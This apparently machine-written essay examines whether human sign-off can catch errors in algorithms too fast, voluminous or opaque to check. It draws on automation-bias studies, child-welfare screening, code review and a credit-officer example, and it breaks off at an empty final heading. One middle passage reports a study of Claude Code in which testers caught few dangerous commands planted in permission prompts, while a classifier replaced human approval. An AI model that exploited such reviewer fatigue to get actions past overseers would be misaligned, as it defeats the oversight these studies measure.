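# Human Sign-Off on Algorithms Too Complex to Check

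## What is a human sign-off supposed to achieve?

A human sign-off is a person's formal approval of an algorithm's output, action or deployment before it takes effect. Banks use sign-offs for credit decisions, hospitals for diagnoses, and trading firms for the programs that send their orders to the market. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Under Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), organisations define checkpoints at which a person must give approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. All of this assumes that the person who signs can tell a good output from a bad one. That assumption is doubtful for many algorithms now in use, because their analysis is too large, too fast or too opaque for the approver to follow.

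In an invented but ordinary case, a machine-learning model at a bank turns two thousand variables about a credit applicant into a single score, which falls below the bank's cut-off. A credit officer has two minutes to confirm the refusal or send the file back, which makes about 240 files in an eight-hour day. Reading every variable would leave her six hundredths of a second for each, so she looks at the income, the sum requested and the score, finds nothing odd, and signs. The score may be wrong because somebody else's unpaid debts have slipped into the applicant's data. The file would still record that a person reviewed the decision, even though nothing she looked at could have revealed the error.

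### What the signature is for

Whether this is a failure depends on what the bank wanted from the signature, and the people who write such requirements seldom say. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of American law, lists nine roles a person might fill in an automated decision process. Most of what people expect from a sign-off falls under four purposes, which don't correspond one-to-one with those roles.

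The most obvious purpose of a sign-off is to catch errors. For Crootof and colleagues, correction includes fixing outputs that are factually wrong, outputs that fit the data but reproduce a bias that society rejects, and outputs that are right in general but wrong for a particular applicant. In the last case, the officer adds knowledge that the system lacks rather than checking its output. She may have heard, for example, that the applicant starts a new job on Monday, which no variable records yet. She can use that fact without understanding how the model works, but she has to know that the model has not already counted it.

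A sign-off can also give the affected person a hearing. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell argues that public authorities owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can grasp what the decision will do to them. The reviewer cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it. A sign-off also makes a named person responsible for the decision. Crootof and colleagues add more mundane reasons, including slowing a process down, preserving a job, and having proof that something was done. They point out that a regulator may want a person involved even if this doesn't improve accuracy, or reduces it.

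A sign-off can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. If the bank had the officer spend twenty minutes with every refused applicant, the applicants would get something like a hearing, but the stray debts in the data would still go unnoticed. Accuracy might even fall if she gave way to those who plead well. And if she listened but had no power to change the result, the meeting would not satisfy the rule in *Morgan* either.

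A sign-off is most worrying when it assigns responsibility but does not correct errors. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the US destroyer John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control between stations without noticing. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman saw it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. No one had signed off on an algorithm's output, but the blame fell on the nearest person with formal control, as it can with a sign-off. The researcher Madeleine Elish has called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car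 that takes the impact. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes up her point that blaming this person can protect the faulty system, which stays in use.

### Approving an output, approving a system, watching it run

The credit officer approves one output at a time. Researchers call this a human in the loop, because each output or action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a bank might let the model refuse applicants automatically while a supervisor follows the refusals on a screen. Usage varies, and the *Model AI Governance Framework (Second Edition)* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses "human-over-the-loop" for the supervisory role. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank chose that approach for its anti-money-laundering model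 and let the model make decisions about transactions.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) cited laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must monitor for rare faults, and then asked who would notice when the alarm itself had failed.

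Somebody at the bank approved the model before the credit officer began using it, and that approval is a different job from the credit officer's. The approver may have weeks to check how often the model's scores were wrong on thousands of past loans, but cannot say whether tomorrow's applicant will get the right score. The credit officer sees the applicant's file but not the pattern across applicants. If the model marks down everyone from one district by a few points, no single file will look wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore separate real-time oversight, which corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at results in aggregate over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. A bank that relies only on the credit officer has, at best, real-time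 oversight.

Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop systems by how much the person contributes to the result. Borrowing from the theory of computation, they treat the whole process as a program that can pause and query an outside source of answers, an "oracle", which here is the human. A query counts only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the option of stopping the process altogether does not count. If the program makes no such query, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". In their route planner example, this is a driver who can only take or ignore the proposed route. If the program makes exactly one and returns the answer as its output, the person performs an "endpoint action", as when the driver picks from several routes. If it makes more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, there is "involved interaction", as when the driver answers a series of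 questions about the purpose and timing of the trip.

By this test, a bare sign-off is trivial monitoring, because an officer who can only confirm the score or withhold her signature can block a result but not improve it. Chiodo and colleagues accept that blocking can be crucial for safety. Where safety matters, they favour involved interaction, which gives the person more chances to spot problems before the end. But each added point where a person's answer can change the computation makes the result harder to predict and explain, and nobody can interact with the algorithm that closely 240 times a day.

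### Why the reviewer may be unable to check

The simplest obstacle to human sign-off is speed. A trading program can place and cancel an order before a person has read it, so people cannot approve each order and can only approve the program or the limits within which it runs. Bainbridge similarly concluded that industrial plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build such a plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

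Bainbridge also argued that where engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person can, using more dimensions and more exact criteria. An operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound standard for "acceptable" either. She called this "an impossible task". Her argument covers only real-time checking and leaves open what a person could establish later, with more time.

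Volume is a separate problem. The credit officer could probably find the stray debts in an afternoon by telephoning the applicant, asking for the original records and comparing them with the file, but she cannot do that for 240 files. Social media moderators have the same problem, with seconds to judge each item that an automated system has flagged. Hiring more reviewers would help with volume, but not with speed. Asking the existing reviewers for more signatures would not help with either. Bainbridge noted that plants had long made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

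Opacity remains even when the reviewer has plenty of time. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of it. The first is deliberate secrecy. The bank may have licensed the model from a company that will not disclose how it works, to protect its trade or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is a lack of technical literacy, as when the company provides the code but the loan officer cannot read it. The third is the scale of machine learning and the form its results take. Training adjusts a very large number of internal weights together until the predictions fit past data, and nothing in that procedure makes the weights correspond to reasons a person would recognise. An expert with full access could recompute the score exactly and still be unable to explain, in terms a lender would use, why this applicant fell short.

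The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or expert help deals with technical illiteracy, but neither removes the mismatch between the computation and human reasoning. The usual answer to that mismatch is software that generates explanations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such tools mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal its limits in exceptional ones, where a reviewer would most need an explanation.

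### What a meaningful review requires

A review is meaningful if it could change the outcome for good reason, which requires a reviewer with evidence, competence, time and authority. The EDPS draws a similar list from Sterz and colleagues (2024), who hold that oversight is effective only if the overseer has the means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions". Intentions are easy to forget, but they belong on the list. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, likewise include incentives among what a reviewer may lack. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement.

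The credit officer sees a score and a few fields. To catch the stray debts, she would need the records from which the bank built the variables and some indication of how reliable the score is for similar applicants. Bad evidence can be worse than none. Crootof and colleagues recount that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff acted on these readings and, in doing so, uncovered the core.

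To be competent here, she needs to understand both lending and the model. She knows lending, but she may have no idea how the model behaves with, for example, the self-employed. This gap is common. The EDPS says that judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, and sometimes followed its recommendations without evaluating them critically.

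How much time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS observes that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. Two minutes is long enough for the officer to see that the income field is blank, but not to trace a debt.

A reviewer needs more than a "return" button to have real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, thin training, unclear guidelines, and some local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The credit officer is in much the same position if she must justify to her manager every file she returns but none that she signs.

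The officer's intentions also matter, and the bank shapes them through what it rewards. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) were formally responsible for validating debt notices that a computer had produced by matching tax and welfare data. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume. More direct evidence for credit comes from Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some participants saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An officer with ample time and full authority might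 still let a biased refusal stand if she thinks the bank prefers it.

The bank could supply most of what is missing by giving her the original records, fifteen minutes for each file, and a manager who does not mind when she returns files. She could then properly review the inputs and add what she knows about the applicant. But she still could not review the computation if its opacity is of Burrell's last kind. Her signature may therefore cover one part of the decision that she checked properly and another that she did not check at all, and the form will probably not show which is which.

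The bank's statistics won't show whether the reviewer is checking the model's decisions. If she confirms 238 of 240 refusals, the model may be very good, or she may be confirming them as a formality. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against conflating the two and suggest more informative measures, such as the time spent on each case and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find.

### The ironies of automation

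Competence also fades with disuse. Bainbridge's paper describes ways in which automation produces the opposite of what designers intend, and the central one concerns practice. Designers automate the work because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without practice. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows. An experienced operator who has spent some years monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

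Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The same could happen at the bank. An officer who spent ten years judging applications by hand can check a score against her own sense of what a sound borrower looks like, but a successor who has only ever confirmed scores lacks that sense. Judgment may be harder to learn in lending than in a chemical plant, because the feedback is slow and partial. A bad loan takes months or years to show itself, and a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to prove the refusal wrong. Applying Bainbridge's concern to credit is an inference, since she wrote about process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Her observations have lasted well in other fields, though. *The ironies of automation still going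 strong at 30*, a review of three domains some three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

Making the system more reliable does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators where that is impractical, though she conceded that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. At the bank, officers could decide some applications before they see the score. This would keep their judgement in use, but it would take up some of the time the bank bought the model to save.

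## How often do reviewers catch an algorithm's errors?

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers are checking is to plant errors among the outputs and measure the share they stop, known as their catch rate. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a large test of this kind on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, Claude Code had paused before acting to show the user the command and ask her to approve or refuse it, which made her a human in the loop many times a day.

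Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers from a research vendor, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

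The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers mostly failed to catch what the classifier missed, so they would have added little as a second check. They blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, which suggests that a reviewer as attentive as they were would have caught about one in twenty of its misses. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved.

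Anthropic's figures from ordinary use suggest why. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a larger piece of work. Neither figure measures how often users catch errors, because most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. But a plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and the user can compare it with what she asked for. A permission prompt shows one command, often in the middle of other work, and there may be hundreds in a day. Many users stop reading them altogether. At some point, 62% have switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

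The 13.6% calls for caution, partly because Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so developers at work could do worse. Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

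Anthropic also has some evidence from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is consistent with the experiment's result but weaker, because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The study is good evidence that people catch little when they approve a long run of mostly harmless requests, but it doesn't give a catch rate that applies to reviewers elsewhere.

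### Automation bias among experts

Radiologists are a harder test of the idea that reviewers miss errors, because they have years of training and examine each case individually. They are still subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two forms of this bias: errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking contrary information into account.

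*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They graded each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a grade they believed came from an AI system. The suggested grade was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%. These percentages are close to catch rates, but they don't count cases where a radiologist rejected the suggested grade but chose another wrong one.

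*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of the bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the researchers only simulated the AI system. The percentages also compare mammograms given a correct suggestion with the twelve given a wrong one, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have graded those twelve unaided.

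*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison on a small scale. Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected these readers more than it did the radiologists in the mammogram study, but 30 readings per group are too few to estimate how much more.

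A newer study in *Radiology* tracked where readers looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated nothing to find. On those cases the readers also fixed their gaze less often and for shorter periods. This suggests that some of the harm happens before readers weigh the evidence, because a reader who does not look at part of an image has nothing to set against the AI's suggestion, however good her judgement.

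Catch rates also vary widely with the kind of error, so a hospital that reported a single rate for its readers would hide large differences. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those about small ones, and 21% of those about benign masses.

### Overriding the wrong outputs

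Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of disregarding an algorithm, typically after seeing it make mistakes. It appeared in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, whose participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

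The researchers had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They trained models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some decided alone, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

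Participants chose the applicant the model rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when the gap was two grades. Most would have earned significantly more by following the model's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model, which favoured men, discriminated against women. The participants ignored much of the advice, good or bad, but the discriminatory model influenced them even after an explicit warning. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment was artificial, with strangers and small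 sums, but the participants did this kind of work for a living.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found both failures in public agencies. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green reads the research as showing that people who depart from an algorithm's advice usually do so in the wrong cases.

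Wrong rejections matter because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. As an illustration with invented volumes, suppose that an algorithm produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, catches errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, and wrongly rejects 3% of the correct outputs. (The 3% is borrowed from the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts. Anthropic does not say how many of those refusals were mistakes, so it is only an assumption here.)

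| | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 100 | 86 | 0 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 297 | 297 |
| Total wrong decisions | 100 | 383 | 297 |

The reviewer catches about 14 of the algorithm's 100 errors and creates 297 new ones by rejecting correct outputs. Fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 311 rejections is justified. Even a reviewer who caught every error would make more wrong decisions than the algorithm alone if she rejected 3% of the correct outputs.

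In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, she reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With these numbers, she could reject about 14 of the 9,900 correct outputs before these rejections outnumbered the errors she catches. This condition gets harder to meet as algorithms improve and *e* falls.

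Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are. The reviewer wrongly rejects about 22 outputs for each error she stops. If a rejection takes a developer ten seconds and the error would have deleted a company's database, the review is worthwhile. If the outputs are loan approvals, she refuses 22 creditworthy people for each bad loan she prevents. Reviewing 10,000 files at the credit officer's two minutes per file also takes 333 hours, or about 25 hours for each error caught.

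### Where people improve on the algorithm

People sometimes improve on an algorithm. The largest collection of experiments on when they do is in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared their performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

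People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better by itself, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as sign-off does, the latter figure was −0.27. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results come close to a test of sign-off. Confidence levels and explanations, which designers often add to help the person decide, made no significant difference.

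The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 birds wrong, so to reach 90% the participants must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least four more correct AI answers per hundred than incorrect ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better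 at telling when to trust themselves over the AI.

Organisations tend to adopt algorithms that outperform their staff, and in those cases the experiments found that leaving the final decision to a human lowers accuracy. This is a problem for the usual argument for sign-off. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the results vary widely between experiments, that much of the variation remains unexplained, and that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble those at work. Sign-off also has purposes other than accuracy.

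De-Arteaga and colleagues offer the best evidence of successful review in practice. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff an algorithm that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The staff decided which calls to send for investigation. The system marked the riskiest calls as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong inputs into some of the scores, often by returning zero where a family had a record. This let the researchers compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

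Staff caught many of the faulty scores. Among calls that showed a mid-range score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, compared with about 30% when it was not. The investigators who visited the families largely agreed, opening a case for more than half of the underestimated calls and 15% of the others in that range.

False alarms were harder to catch. Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the mark. The nine-point gap shows that they detected some difference, but they still followed most of the wrong marks. The study measured errors against the correctly calculated score, so it shows that people can make up for bad data, but not whether they would notice a flaw in the model itself.

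De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what had made the difference, but they name several likely causes. The staff had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, where the correct history was still visible. They knew how to read those records because they had been doing the job before the score existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The credit officer in the earlier example faced a similar fault, the stray debts in the file, without these advantages.

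Independent evidence seems to be the main reason the hotline staff caught errors when the other reviewers did not. The staff could find a fact that contradicted the score without understanding how the algorithm worked. The hotel-review readers had only the text, which they were bad at judging. The results for Dratsch's radiologists are harder to explain, because wrong suggestions misled them even though they had the whole image, the training to read it and no need for anyone's approval. One possible reason is that a BI-RADS grade is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can shift a reader's view without contradicting any plain fact. Another is that the radiologists received the AI's suggestion together with the image, while the hotline staff also had the caller's own account. On this evidence, being able to decide the case well without the algorithm is close to a requirement for catching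 its errors, but does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch them.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

All these experiments gave the reviewer a fixed number of cases. At work, an algorithm that speeds up production also gives reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company over 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

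The company nearly reached its target after ten months. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and in the human reviews that remained, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes made after a change had gone in. This result deserves weight because we would expect it if the lost human attention had not been catching many serious faults, or if the automated reviewers had made up for it. But both measures count only faults that somebody noticed by April 2026. They also don't measure any loss in the team's knowledge of the code, which review helps to spread. He and colleagues caution that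 this was one company with unusually good conditions for AI, and that developers chose when to start using it.

The evidence from open-source software is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in a project went through faster, with less scrutiny, than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI accounted for it. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work.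 *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem as an inequality. If *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* the time a proper review of one takes, and *C* the reviewers' total time, then proper review is possible only if

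*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the credit officer spent fifteen minutes on each file, as suggested earlier, her 240 files would take 60 hours a day, the work of seven and a half officers. If the bank does not hire more officers, it must leave some files unread or have her read all of them less carefully. Naito points out that the institution may not notice. If a fraction *p* of *V* outputs is wrong and reviewers detect a fraction *d* of the errors, the institution learns of *V* × *p* × *d* errors and misses *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). As volume rises and *d* falls, the number of missed errors grows.

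Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers otherwise stays the same, doubling the reviewers at the outset postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. After that, the institution has to double them again. Naito assumes steady compound growth and does not measure it. The calculation is meant for fields such as patents and scientific publishing, where anyone can submit. A hospital whose caseload depends on its number of patients may be able to keep up.

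Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

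Developers also now use AI to help them review. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The study found no evidence that this removes the difficulty with volume. The AI's comments on a pull request also add to what reviewers must check, and 89% of respondents reported checking whether those comments were valid.

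### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about disused skills to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite a study of experienced developers who relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The developers had become less familiar with the code and found it hard to locate even simple faults. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could help shape the next system, because AI developers train systems partly on people's reactions to them.

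Their position paper draws on uneven evidence, including developers' own accounts of tedium and early findings such as lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of the experiments in this section followed the same reviewers for years to see whether their catch rates fell.

When the AI suggested the wrong grade for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists still got 45.5% right, and inexperienced ones got 19.8% right. If future radiologists trained with AI and never got beyond the lower figure, the catch rate would fall by more than half. This is a rough extrapolation, because the radiologists in the experiment differed in experience but had all trained in the ordinary way, and none had lost a skill.

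De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own encouraging result. The hotline staff had learned to screen calls from the records alone, and it is unclear whether people hired after the hotline adopted the score would do as well.

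## Can a person check an analysis they could not have produced?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County caught faulty risk scores partly because they knew how to screen calls without one. But if a reviewer needs that ability, it is unclear why she needs the algorithm. Relins and Birks (2026) describe this dilemma in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. To find an error in an analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the system's contribution redundant, or work it out herself, which repeats the work that the organisation bought the system to do.

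Relins and Birks's argument is about general-purpose AI in policing, meaning systems built on large language models that will attempt any task a user can describe. Suppose a detective receives a one-page summary of 300 pages of witness statements. To find out whether it leaves out the one statement that clears the suspect, she has to read the statements, and by then she could have written the summary herself. Relins and Birks do not extend the argument to narrow tools, such as a score for the risk of reoffending. Developers have measured how often such a tool is wrong, and the reviewer is asked only to decide whether the score makes sense given what else she knows, not to check how the tool produced it.

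The paper concludes that police forces should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can show how it behaves on specific police tasks. It is a preprint and reports no experiment of its own, so its conclusion depends largely on whether the dilemma holds.

It holds only if checking takes as long as producing, and if somebody checks everything. Suppose that a person needs *T* hours to produce an analysis and *k* × *T* hours to check one, and that she checks a share *s* of what the system produces. The system then saves this fraction of the original work, leaving aside its running costs and the time she spends redoing what she rejects:

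1 − *s* × *k*

If *s* and *k* are both 1, as in Relins and Birks's case, no time is saved. A detective who could check each summary in a tenth of the time it takes to write one would save 90% of her writing time. If she instead checked one summary in twenty from start to finish, she would save 95%, but she would miss any errors in the other nineteen.

"Redundant" is also too strong, because a second analysis can catch mistakes in the first even if it saves no time. A reviewer can also sometimes spot an error without knowing the right answer. If the summary places the suspect in Leeds on a day he spent in custody, the detective knows it is wrong, even if she knows nothing else about that day. One contradiction is enough to reject the summary, but finding none in a quick reading is only weak evidence that the summary is sound, which is what she states by signing it.

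Chiodo and colleagues note that a person generally needs to be more competent to solve a given problem if the system can consult her only once, at the end, than if it can consult her repeatedly. For example, the detective could approve the list of relevant witnesses, then the timeline, then the summary. Each check would be easier than judging the finished page, though together they might take longer.

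### Where checking is cheap and where it is not

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 by trial division means trying up to 24 primes, from 2 to 89. Anyone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. A computer can instantly multiply two large primes to get a 600-digit product, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from that product. A reviewer can check the factors without knowing how the system found them, so the system's opacity does no harm here.

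Similarly, the detective can look up a quotation with a page number in a minute, although finding it in 300 pages might have taken her a day. But she can only look up what the summary contains. Relins and Birks point out that an analysis can mislead by omitting or over-emphasising evidence even if every statement in it is correct. The summary may therefore be quick to check for accuracy but slow to check for completeness, which may matter more for the suspect.

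Software has a similar gap. Programmers write automatic tests that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who gave general-purpose models programming tasks with such tests and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. An easy check covers only the property it tests, so the person who approves the program has to judge whether that property is the one that matters.

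Forecasts are harder to check, because repeating the work does not settle whether they were right. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 20% chance of default. If a second analyst also arrives at 20%, that shows only that the two methods agree. The applicant's outcome is also weak evidence, since if the figure is right, about one in five such borrowers should default and the rest should repay.

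The bank can check many forecasts together. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 20% risk each, about 200 should default. If defaults are independent, chance typically moves that number by about 13 either way (the square root of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), so 260 defaults would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. But this evidence is as slow and partial as the feedback officers learn from, and a recession can raise defaults everywhere at once and make a sound model look bad.

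Relins and Birks are therefore right that a score can be workable, but the credit officer's signature does not make it so. She cannot verify the 20%, however skilled she is, so the score's accuracy has to be established by testing on many cases.

### The proof that exhausted its referees

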